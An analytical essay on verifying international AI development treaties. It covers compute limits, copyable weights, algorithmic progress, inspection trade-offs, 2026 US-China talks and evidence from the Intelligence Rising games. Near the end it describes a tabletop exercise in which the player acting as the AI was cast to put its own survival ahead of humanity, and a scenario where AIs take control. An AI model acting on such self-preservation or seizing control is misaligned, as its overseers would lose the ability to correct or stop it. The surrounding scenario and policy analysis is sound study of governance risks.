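# Testing international AI verification regimes against covert research: what games show about secret programmes

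## What an AI agreement would limit and why compliance is hard to check

An international agreement on AI development would commit states to limits on the AI systems they build or how they use them. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping the agreement. It is separate from enforcement, which is what the other parties do about a breach. Verification is hard in large part because a party could run a covert programme, which is AI development that the agreement forbids and that the party hides while claiming to comply.

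Suppose that the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Both governments announce the limit, and the best-known laboratories in both countries keep to it. American satellites can photograph Chinese data centres, and analysts can estimate from the power lines and cooling plant how much computing they do. But the analysts cannot tell whether the computers are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Beijing has the same problem with American data centres. Each government also suspects that a rival who cheated for a year could build a system that nobody else could match. If Washington thinks this likely enough, it has a reason to start its own hidden project as insurance, and Beijing can infer that Washington has this reason.

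Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that readers treat their whole survey as an answer to this question about Washington and Beijing, and they assume that any cheater has a state's resources. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a longer study led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that states want to demonstrate their own compliance while looking for ways around the checks. Most of the analysis below comes from these two works. They share an author, Aaron Scher, so where they agree, their views are not fully independent.

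### What goes into an AI model

Developers build a model from data, algorithms and compute. The model learns from the data, which can be text, images or other material. The algorithms are the code that turns data into a working system. Compute is the processing power this takes, and it comes from specialised chips. Analysts often count a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), based on Nvidia's H100 chip.

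In a training run, thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the long list of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the file of trained weights and enough chips can run the model. After the main run, developers usually do fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that shapes behaviour. Using the finished model is called inference. According to Harack and colleagues, the largest models at the time they wrote took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create.

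A training run at the imaginary treaty's limit of 10²⁶ operations would occupy roughly 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days. This assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, about 40 per cent of its top speed, and so performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations over the 100 days.

Harack and colleagues think compute is the easiest of the three inputs to govern, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and fit with controls. Data and algorithms are information, and a state that wanted to control algorithms would have to control the people who know them.

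### What an agreement could limit

States could make many kinds of agreement about AI, most of which involve no limits. Harack and colleagues sort the possible agreements into five families by what verifying them would require. Their ratings are the judgement of a large group of specialists, based on the literature and conversations across several disciplines, and nobody has yet tried out a full regime.

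| Family of agreement | Example | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Supplying AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
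| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and answering an emergency in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" on transfers depend on whether the giver can accept the risk that the receiver will misuse what it is given. A treaty that caps training is a regulating agreement, the type for which verification is currently weakest. Agreements of this type can set limits at several points.

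Limits on the size of training runs have drawn the most attention. Governments fear dangerous models, and training compute is a stand-in that only sometimes indicates danger. Scher and Thiergart chose to study this limit partly because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support a rule written directly in terms of safety. A training limit also misses capability from other sources. Newer models can do better by using more compute on each question after training, and both works accept that future rules may also have to cover inference.

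An agreement could instead limit the number of chips a state holds, or require it to keep them in declared data centres, meaning sites it has reported to the other parties. Either rule would constrain harmless computing as well as dangerous computing, but an inspector can count chips without learning what they compute.

States could also forbid particular kinds of research, such as work on AI systems that design their own successors. A few people can do this research with ideas and modest experiments, and much of the evidence is in their heads. Alternatively, states could regulate only deployment, meaning which models may run, where, and for what purposes. Scher and Thiergart point out that to verify this, the parties would have to know about and monitor all inference by every copy of a model.

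Harack and colleagues favour limiting chips and the creation of models over limiting what people later do with them. They compare this with controlling coal and steel instead of tanks. This approach makes some sense while nobody knows which uses of AI will matter most in war or the economy, but it shifts the burden of verification to activities that look innocent.

### Proving that something does not exist

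A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no similar way to show that it has no secret laboratory. Even if it opens every building on its list and explains what every team there does, the other side may still wonder whether the list is complete. Domestic laws against forbidden research, even when backed by prosecutions, do not settle the matter, because the same government could be secretly running a programme that breaks them.

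Some past agreements avoided this problem because the things they limited were large. Harack and colleagues note that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up. National technical means were enough. These are a state's own ways of watching another from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. For AI, they can reveal the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power stations. Spies and hackers may sometimes learn much more, but Harack and colleagues do not expect them to provide reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres.

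Verifiers can partly overcome the difficulty of proving that no covert programme exists. They ask each party for declarations, which are finite and concrete, and check those while also looking for anything left out. Where the total quantity of a necessary input is known, they can compare it with the amount they find. If sales and production records put a country's stock at one million H100e, and inspectors find 970,000 at declared sites, a covert programme could still exist, but it could have no more than the missing 30,000.

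In the imaginary treaty, that ceiling is uncomfortably high. A three per cent shortfall would allow a training run at the limit in 100 days, or one at three times the limit in 300. The method also depends on knowing the total, so a secret chip factory would make the accounts misleading. Harack and colleagues observe, however, that money and engineers tied up in known production are not available for secret production, which allows at least a rough estimate of the uncertainty. Analysts have tried to estimate how much compute a state could keep off the books.

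### Chips with many uses, weights that copy, training that spreads

Finding AI chips would reveal much less than finding a missile in a silo, which is itself evidence of a missile programme. The same hardware that trains a forbidden model also serves chatbots and runs scientific simulations. Harack and colleagues report that it is very difficult to classify what chips are doing from data about their use, even when their operator is hiding nothing. An operator with something to hide can also make the workload look ordinary. The category of "AI chip" is itself hard to define, because the most powerful consumer graphics processors come close to the specialised kind. An agreement would have to either leave a gap by excluding them or cover hardware found in shops and homes.

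Model weights raise a different difficulty because they are a file, which is easy to copy and hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If a state trained a model before the treaty came into force and then deleted it in front of inspectors, they would have seen only one copy deleted. Showing that no other copy exists requires the same negative proof as before, but for a much smaller object. A state could also get around a training limit by stealing a finished model, which would give it the benefit of the training run without using the chips. Where a developer has released weights to the public, anyone can modify the model and run it on a small scale with consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars, Harack and colleagues estimate. An agreement on large training runs would not restrict that model, however capable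 it is.

A forbidden run may not need a giant building, because developers can divide training among several data centres that exchange updates over a network. Google has already trained a version of its Gemini model this way. With no limits in force, companies put large runs in a few large sites because that is convenient. Scher and Thiergart expect a treaty to change this, since a state that was breaking a limit would have a motive to scatter the work. They give the example of combining groups of about 5,000 chips. In the imaginary treaty, six such groups are enough for a run at the limit, and inspectors who visited only the biggest sites could miss all of them.

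How much efficiency a scattered run loses is debatable. Harack and colleagues assume the loss is minimal, which they call a pessimistic choice, made so that their proposals still work if it is true. If the losses are large, a covert programme needs more chips and is easier to find. Scher and Thiergart conclude that more effort should go into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for secret buildings, and this holds whether the losses are small or large.

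### How a fixed limit loses force

As algorithms improve, the same capability takes less compute. A limit set as a fixed number of operations therefore weakens each year, even if everyone obeys it.

To see how fast, suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations with the algorithms available on the day of signing, so the limit of 10²⁶ leaves a tenfold margin. Suppose also, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for that model by two-thirds every year. After *t* years the model takes 10²⁷ ÷ 3ᵗ operations, which the last column below converts into chips at the speed assumed earlier.

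| Years after signing | Operations the dangerous model takes | Compared with the limit | H100 chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 10 times | 290,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 times | 96,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 times | 32,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.37 times | 11,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.12 times | 3,600 |

The margin runs out when 3ᵗ reaches 10, a little over two years after signing. From then on, a state can build the dangerous model openly and lawfully. In general, a margin of *M* lasts log *M* ÷ log *r* years, where *r* is the yearly factor of improvement. A tenfold margin lasts 3.3 years if *r* is 2 and one year if *r* is 10. Negotiators gain little by starting with a bigger margin. If *r* is 3, a hundredfold margin lasts only two years and a month longer than a tenfold one.

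The last column matters just as much for verification. On the day of signing, a covert programme to build this model needs 290,000 chips, a very large number to hide. Four years later it needs 3,600, fewer than in one of the groups Scher and Thiergart have in mind. An inspection system that was good enough at the start could therefore fail later even if nobody found a new way to cheat it.

The parties could address this by lowering the limit on a schedule, but the treaty would eventually cover universities and ordinary companies, and inspectors would have more sites to watch. To keep a tenfold margin in this example, the parties would have to divide the limit by three every year. By the fourth year it would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which some 360 chips can perform in 100 days.

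The other remedy is to slow algorithmic progress, which is one reason to consider limits on research. A treaty that limits only training might still slow progress somewhat, because researchers test new algorithms by training models and would have less room for large tests. But a covert programme could keep its discoveries secret, and outsiders would then not know the true value of *r*. Harack and colleagues again plan for the bad case, in which progress is rapid, and Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of the subject.

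### What inspections expose

The inspected state will not let inspectors see everything, although that would reduce most of these problems. It can have honest reasons for refusing, because the evidence that demonstrates compliance often contains other information that a rival could use. For example, an inspector who visits a base to count nuclear warheads also learns about the base and its weak points. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off, and Harack and colleagues treat it as the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they examine.

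Iraq in the 1990s is their example of how severe the conflict can become. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that they would expose how his security apparatus worked, and that foreign powers would use the knowledge to attack his regime. A government that turns inspectors away may be hiding a breach or protecting something unrelated to the agreement, and to an outside verifier the two look alike. Even the number of visits can obstruct negotiations, as it did in the talks between the United States and the Soviet Union that led to the 1963 nuclear test ban.

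The trade-off is more severe when the information is more sensitive and when the inspector sees more of it than the question requires. It is less severe when the other side already knows some of the information, and if a rival's spies already knew everything a visit would reveal, the visit would give away no secrets.

Checking compliance with an AI agreement would expose sensitive information. To confirm that a training run stayed within the limit and did what its owner declared, an inspector would want to see the code, the data, the records of the run and perhaps the weights, which are what a competitor would most like to steal. Armed forces that come to depend on AI chips will also not want an adversary to have a list of where the chips are, because the adversary could use it to choose targets. Concern about trade secrets alone can be enough to block a verification system. The Biological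 Weapons Convention has no formal one, in part because effective checks would have required inspectors to look deep into the civilian biotechnology industry.

Engineers hope to ease the conflict with equipment that would give inspectors the answer they need and reveal nothing else. Harack and colleagues think such equipment could be ready within a few years if governments worked at it seriously. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more cautious. They say that most of the methods they review need years of development, but that physical access can often take the place of missing technology. That is true, but a treaty signed soon would then have to rely on people walking through data centres, which brings back the conflict.

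### The talks between Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development, but they have held talks on and off. Officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) recounts that the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. A new dialogue came out of the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026.

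The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on Xi's state visit to Washington in September, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council confirming both points in almost the same words, except that the Council used the term "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side, said on 10 November that the dialogue would include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

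Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also about the hardest promise to check that they could have made, because rules for AI in weapons are at the bottom of the table above, with very limited verification today and limited verification after five years of work.

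Trump and Xi disagree about limiting AI development. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The two leaders are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

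Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, says the September arrangements are not arms control, because they have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to try to avoid misreading each other. Asia Society adds a bureaucratic reason to expect slow progress. In both capitals, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people with authority. A verification regime would need that knowledge and authority in one place, because someone has to decide what an inspector's finding means.

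Scholars have gone further than the diplomats. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries could turn general aims into claims that the other side can check. They too say that practical arrangements need further research and testing.

### Ways to test a regime that does not exist

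No treaty is in force, so there is no record of compliance or cheating to study. The available evidence comes from four kinds of substitute, which support quite different conclusions.

A mathematical game reduces the problem to players, choices and payoffs, and works out what a player who cares only about the payoffs would do. The treaty from the opening makes a small one. Give a state 3 points for each year in which both sides comply, 5 for a year in which it cheats and the other complies, and 1 for a year in which both race openly. Let it value each year's points at nine tenths of the year before. If the rival discovers the cheating, the treaty collapses and both race for ever after. Permanent compliance is then worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 points, and permanent racing is worth 10. A state that cheats for one year, and goes back to complying if nobody notices, can expect

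5 + 0.9 × [30 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p*] = 32 − 18*p*,

where *p* is the chance of discovery. Cheating pays only if *p* is below one in nine, about 11 per cent. So verification can be far from perfect and still hold the treaty together.

The chance of discovery needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the gain from cheating. If a year of successful cheating is worth 12 points instead of 5, the required chance rises to a half. Above 21 points, even certain discovery fails to deter, because it comes after the gain. Governments seem to have reasoned similarly about real weapons. The great powers accepted a ban on biological weapons without a verification system partly because, as Harack and colleagues relate, they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. For chemical weapons, states refused a ban for decades until they had worked out how to verify one. The mathematics cannot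 determine how much cheating on an AI agreement would be worth, or the chance of discovery, *p*, that a given set of inspectors would achieve.

A red-team review examines *p* more directly. Its organisers ask people to find ways a plan or system would fail, for instance by asking engineers how they would hide a training run from a particular monitoring device. One good attack shows that the device has a flaw, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the device is secure, since a hostile state would have more time and money than the reviewers.

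A scenario is a story about a possible future, written without opposing players. It can trace how one event might lead to another, such as how the discovery of a laboratory might bring down a treaty, and it can show consequences that a table of payoffs leaves out. But its writers decide how clever the cheat is and what the inspectors find.

In a tabletop exercise, teams act for states or companies, and a facilitator decides the results of their actions. The players bargain over an agreement, decide whether to keep it, and judge whether their opponents are lying, and they can surprise the people who designed the game. That makes exercises the best of the four for learning why players hide a programme and what they do when they suspect one. Exercises are a poor guide to whether inspectors would find a hidden programme, because in most games the facilitator decides that by judgement or with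 dice.

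## Secret research and broken treaties in the Intelligence Rising games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and technology companies as AI advances over a decade or more. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed it mainly for teaching, but it has also become the main source of evidence on how players behave after they sign an AI agreement. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what three facilitators learned from running 43 games. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow the most advanced AI or to develop it jointly. At least one party usually defected from these agreements, and the defector was a team with a large research capacity.

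The result is hard to interpret without knowing the game's rules, which determine how a team can cheat, what it gains, and who finds out.

### How a game runs

The *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) traces the game to 2017, when the researcher Shahar Avin took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI that "did not end well". Avin and two colleagues ran free-form versions for the next two years. In 2019 a larger group turned these into a game with fixed teams and rules, and in 2020 the team built an online version because of the pandemic.

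The four teams in the standard game are the United States, China, an American technology company and a Chinese one. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that brief new players, the companies are Alphabet and Tencent. A team usually has two or three people. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power (hacking, and defence against it) and budget. It also has a stock of "AI talent" to spend on research, where "talent" means researchers, data and compute combined.

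A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour to play. It has four steps:

1. The teams negotiate, in the open or in private conversations.
2. Each team commits to two policy actions of its own invention, such as a new law, a cyber attack or a treaty proposal, without knowing what the others have chosen. Under the rules on the slides, at least one of the two must be public.
3. Each team assigns its talent to research projects, and may keep the assignment secret.
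4. The facilitator decides the results of all these moves at once, using dice and judgement. Everyone hears the results of public moves, and the facilitator settles the secret ones in private.

The designers limited teams to two policy actions per turn to make attention scarce. A game lasts four to six turns, so a team has only eight to twelve policy actions in total.

Research moves along a technology tree, a chart in which each advance unlocks the next. At the top is radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the game means a single system that pursues goals, or Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised systems that together could do as much as an AGI. When a team deploys either, the facilitator rolls to determine whether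 it is safe.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an earlier version of the game, in which a research project received one die for each unit of talent. A die succeeds on a 5 or a 6. If one success is enough, a project with one unit works a third of the time, one with three units works 1 − (2/3)³ = 70 per cent of the time, and one with five units works 87 per cent of the time. A team with eight units could therefore openly put three on safety research and still give a hidden project an 87 per cent chance of success. A team with two units has little talent to hide and would gain little by hiding it.

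According to the slides, a team wins if one of its powers is three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone deploys AGI or CAIS without enough safety work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe stability starting at 7 out of 10 and dropping to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

When play ends, the facilitator reveals whatever the teams had hidden, and the players discuss it. The games have one advantage over history as a source of evidence, because the facilitator sees every secret move, including those no other player suspected, while historians know only about the treaty violations that someone discovered.

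### The defection check

A team can break a treaty by signing it and then using its ordinary secret moves to assign talent to the forbidden project. Under an optional rule called the defection check, the facilitator secretly asks each party to an agreed treaty whether it will comply or try to defect. Such a treaty is typically led by the United States and China, with the companies' support. The facilitator also indicates how easy defection would be. The less effort the players put into a verification regime, the easier it is to defect.

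Suppose that in the third turn all four teams sign a treaty to stop work on the top level of the tree. The American team has used one policy action to set up an inspectorate, and the other teams have contributed nothing. The facilitator judges this a modest effort and tells each team that hiding a project would be fairly easy. Alphabet, which has the most talent, replies privately that it will defect. The other three comply and begin the next turn believing that everyone has done the same.

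As the earlier calculation showed, whether cheating pays depends on the gain from cheating and on *p*, the chance of discovery. In the defection check, the facilitator bases *p* on an impression of how hard the players tried. Effort is a poor measure of *p*, because hundreds of inspectors at declared data centres might never come near a covert programme elsewhere. The game's scores also include compute in talent, so an inspector has no separate stock of chips to count. The designers later created a separate mechanism for compute after a participant asked for one.

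The facilitators' finding that "usually" at least one party defects is also compatible with most players keeping most of their promises. Suppose a treaty has four parties, each of which cheats one time in six, independently of the others. The chance that all four comply is (5/6)⁴, or 48 per cent, so at least one party defects slightly more than half the time. If each party cheats one time in three, the chance of at least one defection rises to 80 per cent. A high rate of individual compliance would be little comfort to the parties, since one hidden project by a leading developer can defeat the purpose of the treaty. But it would matter to anyone designing inspections, who could concentrate on the few parties able to do real damage.

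### Three facilitators' recollections of 43 games

The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total. Avin facilitated 20, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, including some they ran together. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, and had 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 usually had 8 to 12 players and were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student societies, two insurance companies and staff of AI companies.

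Many players knew the subject well. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked on AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. They were also a narrow group geographically. Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, eight entirely online, and none in China.

Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, recording the main events and rating how strongly each of eleven themes, including agreements and espionage, had featured. They did this for 17 of the 43 games. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated, gave each of the other three a summary of their own forms as a reminder. Those three each listed answers to three broad questions, including one about recurring storylines, strategies and behaviour, and then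 sorted the answers into clusters together.

The result is a set of considered recollections. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many games produced an agreement, in how many a facilitator used the defection check, or how many treaties survived. If "few" means five games, "usually" could mean three of them. They do not give a percentage, which would be nearly meaningless with so few games.

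The facilitators' memories probably also bias the sample, because a treaty that collapses into a cyber war in the last ten minutes makes a better story than one that holds. For 26 games, they had no form to check their memories against.

### How players cheated

Deception was much more common than treaties. In most games, players used underhanded methods in private while presenting themselves as honest and publicly condemning other teams for unethical behaviour. In the treaty example that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, a team playing Microsoft signed a promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities until all the safety research was complete, but continued the forbidden research in secret. This treaty would have been especially hard to verify because it restricted a type of research.

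American companies often deceived their own government, and did so much more often than Chinese companies broke commitments to Beijing. The players for China and its company tended to sit at one table and plan their moves together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. The American government usually had to offer a company something in return for its cooperation, such as favourable regulation. Late in the game, the companies could have at least as much research capacity and cash as the government. Partnerships between the two often left the company with the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced AI.

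This complicates the picture of two states watching each other. An American government could sign a treaty in good faith, comply as far as it knew, and still be in breach because of a laboratory in California. It would need to monitor its own companies before making promises on their behalf. The contrast with China is weaker evidence, because the players came mostly from Europe and the United States and the facilitators found them more comfortable in Western roles. Their portrayal of Tencent as obedient may reflect what educated Westerners believe about Chinese companies.

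In some games, secrecy suited both the company and the government. American companies often objected to developing autonomous weapons, but many times they did the research in secret as part of a bargain with the US government. A rival state judging by their public dispute would have wrongly concluded that the companies were not doing this research.

Theft was among the most common events in the games. Teams stole model weights and the secrets behind new algorithms, often from players who had neglected their defences and found out only near the end. By then, one bloc often led in research and the other in cyber power, so the second could steal what the first had built. Even when a company and its government pooled their cyber power for defence, an attack could succeed with a favourable dice roll.

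Theft was also one of the main ways players discovered secret research. In one example from the study, the American government and Microsoft mount a joint cyber operation against a hidden Tencent project. In another, China and Tencent learn of Alphabet's work on the most advanced AI, either from public research or by spying, and attack to stop it or to be in a position to steal it. Espionage exposed hidden projects, as verification would under a treaty, but with different consequences. An inspector would report a forbidden project to the other parties, who could then discuss what to do, while a spy has a reason to keep quiet and copy it.

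The facilitators noticed that a build-up of military force could be less destabilising than a build-up of cyber power. They tentatively suggest that this was because players could see armies growing, while cyber power could grow through private actions. Players also seemed to feel that a cyber attack violated fewer norms than a military one. If visibility explains the difference, that supports the general case for verification, because rivals were less alarmed by what they could see. The facilitators did not test this by making cyber power visible in some games and hidden in others.

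### Late deals and neglected audits

Many games became a race to the top of the technology tree, followed by negotiations in the last turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw this more often when players portrayed American or Chinese leaders more realistically. Under time pressure, the two states usually failed to agree on terms. When they did rush out an agreement, one side often defected, and the game ended in cyber attacks or military conflict. Agreements could break down this way even in the few games where governments had taken control of their companies and also cooperated internationally, the combination Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider most effective.

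American elections also damaged agreements. The game holds one every two turns and decides it by a die roll, adjusted for events such as unrest or foreign interference. The facilitators found that when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other states could no longer rely on what the previous administration had agreed. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher describes race conditions in general as "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". Verification offers little help when a government abandons a treaty openly, because there is no secret violation to detect. How much a change of president mattered depended on how players portrayed the new one, and the facilitators noticed that even American players were not good at switching between presidents of different parties.

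Players rarely gave priority to audits of the companies' laboratories, despite the deception around them. The two-action limit may explain this, so it is weak evidence that real leaders would neglect verification. An audit policy would have used between an eighth and a twelfth of a government team's actions for the whole game, while the team was also dealing with unemployment, disinformation, elections and perhaps a blockade of Taiwan. A real government can give the job to an agency and carry on with its other business. The neglect still suggests that other demands on leaders' attention can crowd out verification, which would be a problem for any treaty that needed years of preparation.

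In the facilitators' experience, good outcomes were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time, and then signed treaties with rigorous verification. Avin and colleagues reported something similar in 2019 from the first games with fixed rules. Players reached agreements more easily when cooperation began early and kept growing, when they leaned towards helping each other, or when everyone recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology close to completion. Pausing before anyone reached AGI or CAIS also often led to better results, although the facilitators concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

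These observations support the case for early trust more strongly than the case for verification. Players had several turns to build trust or fail to, and the facilitators could watch what followed. But the benefit of verification comes partly from the rules. Where a facilitator used the defection check, the rivals of a team that had invested in verification had just heard that cheating would be hard. If they then complied, they were responding sensibly to a stated risk, which does not show that an actual inspection system would create that risk.

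Treaties did not remove the danger in the game, even when everyone kept them. The facilitator still typically rolled dice to decide whether the most advanced AI was safe. Across all the games, no team that was ready to deploy such a system delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Many of these players worried about AI risk outside the game, and some had spent the afternoon arguing for safety in their roles.

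### How much the rules explain

Asking a team whether it wishes to defect may make defection more likely. A player who had not thought of cheating may take a private question from the person running the game as a hint that defecting is the interesting move. Real leaders need no such prompt, since intelligence services and ambitious officials will bring them the option. But they would also hear from lawyers, diplomats and the people whose careers depended on the treaty, and a team of two or three players gets no such advice unless somebody decides to provide it. Asking is optional, so some of the reported defections may have happened without a prompt, but the published results do not separate these from the prompted ones.

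The facilitators describe the game as implicitly zero-sum and say duplicity is to be expected. The win conditions on the slides largely support this. To win through hard, soft or cyber power or through budget, a team must be well ahead of everyone else. A treaty that halted work on AGI and CAIS would close off the other route to victory, so a team that kept the treaty to the end might not win at all. The game also has outcomes in which every team loses, and these discourage reckless cheating because it can bring them about. But players decide for themselves how to weigh a win for their team against a shared disaster, and a disaster in a game harms nobody. Governments care about relative power, but they also want to survive, trade and be believed next time, and the game offers little reward for any of these.

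The last turn adds a separate incentive to cheat. In the earlier calculation, cheating gained a state 2 points at once, and discovery cost it 2 points in every later year, with each year counting for nine tenths as much as the one before. Now replace years with turns and let the game end. With *k* turns left after the present one, the chance of discovery has to be at least

*p* = 1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵏ)

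to deter a player who cares only about points.

| Turns left after this one | Chance of discovery needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| No fixed end | 11% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 1 | Even certain discovery is not enough |
| 0 | Even certain discovery is not enough |

A verification regime that would easily sustain a permanent treaty can fail completely in the last hour of a game. The table slightly overstates how well the treaty would hold, because it assumes that the other players will comply to the end. A player who expects them to cheat in the final turns has less to lose by cheating first. Under these rules, hasty deals in the final turn would probably collapse whatever the subject of the treaty.

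It is less clear that this makes the collapse unrealistic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect states to believe that the first to build radically transformative AI would gain a decisive advantage. A government that believes this also faces a last turn, because nobody will be able to punish it for cheating once it has won. The only difference from the players is that it would not know when that turn will come. If the most advanced AI instead arrives gradually, with rivals a few months apart and still able to retaliate, there is no last turn, and the failed endgame deals are a poor guide to what governments would do. The facilitators' observations cannot show which of these is right, because the designers made the game end at the top of the technology tree.

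Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped to design the game, ran it and wrote up their own recollections of it. They acknowledge that facilitators push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They also compared notes throughout, so their reports are not independent. They built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and they deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, although they now think the pace was surprisingly accurate. In most turns, a player tries something the rules do not cover, and a facilitator who thinks that races end badly will tend to rule accordingly.

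Better-qualified players behaved similarly in one exercise. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour after the start, the American team had decided to block all chip exports to China, and the moderator had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. This was only one session, and a moderator again set the odds.

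Some evidence supports using role-play to predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on real conflicts. Both experts and novices forecast badly when they were only told to imagine themselves in another person's position. Groups that took on the roles and argued with each other came much closer to what the real parties had decided. The researchers could check these forecasts because the decisions had already been made, but nobody can yet do the same for forecasts about an AI treaty.

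These games therefore provide very little support for the claim that AI treaties usually fail. They better support a weaker claim, that people who understand the dangers of an AI race and have just publicly agreed to stop it will sometimes continue in secret when they have the means. The main objections explain why players found this attractive, but do not imply that it did not happen. The deception in most games also does not depend on the defection check, since every team could make secret moves from the first turn.

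Which teams defected also deserves some weight, although the rules encourage the pattern. A team with more talent rolls more dice and so gets more from a hidden project. The same relationship holds outside the game for a stronger reason, because a state with a million chips can divert 30,000 of them more easily than a state with 50,000 can. Negotiators with a limited number of inspectors would do well to start with the parties that could finish a forbidden model soonest, including companies whose own governments vouch for them.

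## What other exercises show about keeping or breaking an agreement

In Intelligence Rising, some players signed a treaty and then cheated on it. Other recent exercises show less about cheating, because most of their players either never reached an agreement or had no way to break one in secret. They show more about whether a state can get its rival to sign, and about how officials decide what to do when they cannot tell who has attacked them.

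### A pause led by Washington and a pause led by Beijing

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, its story of very fast AI progress. Adler describes one with about a dozen players in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Two players were the American president and his chief of staff, and another represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which made it an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

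One participant has compared two later exercises. In the first, US leaders were much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participant expects real ones to be. They led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the human players won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It would accept neither a catastrophe for humanity nor American dominance through AI. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to. China could not secure a deal, and the AIs won easily.

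The participant attributes much of the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more compute and more influence abroad. Without a deal, it could carry on and probably win the race, at some risk that AI would take control from everyone. China would probably lose, so when the United States proposed a pause, China would accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the benefits. When China proposed a pause, it had nothing to offer that the United States wanted. Even trading partners such as Brazil would not support China's proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

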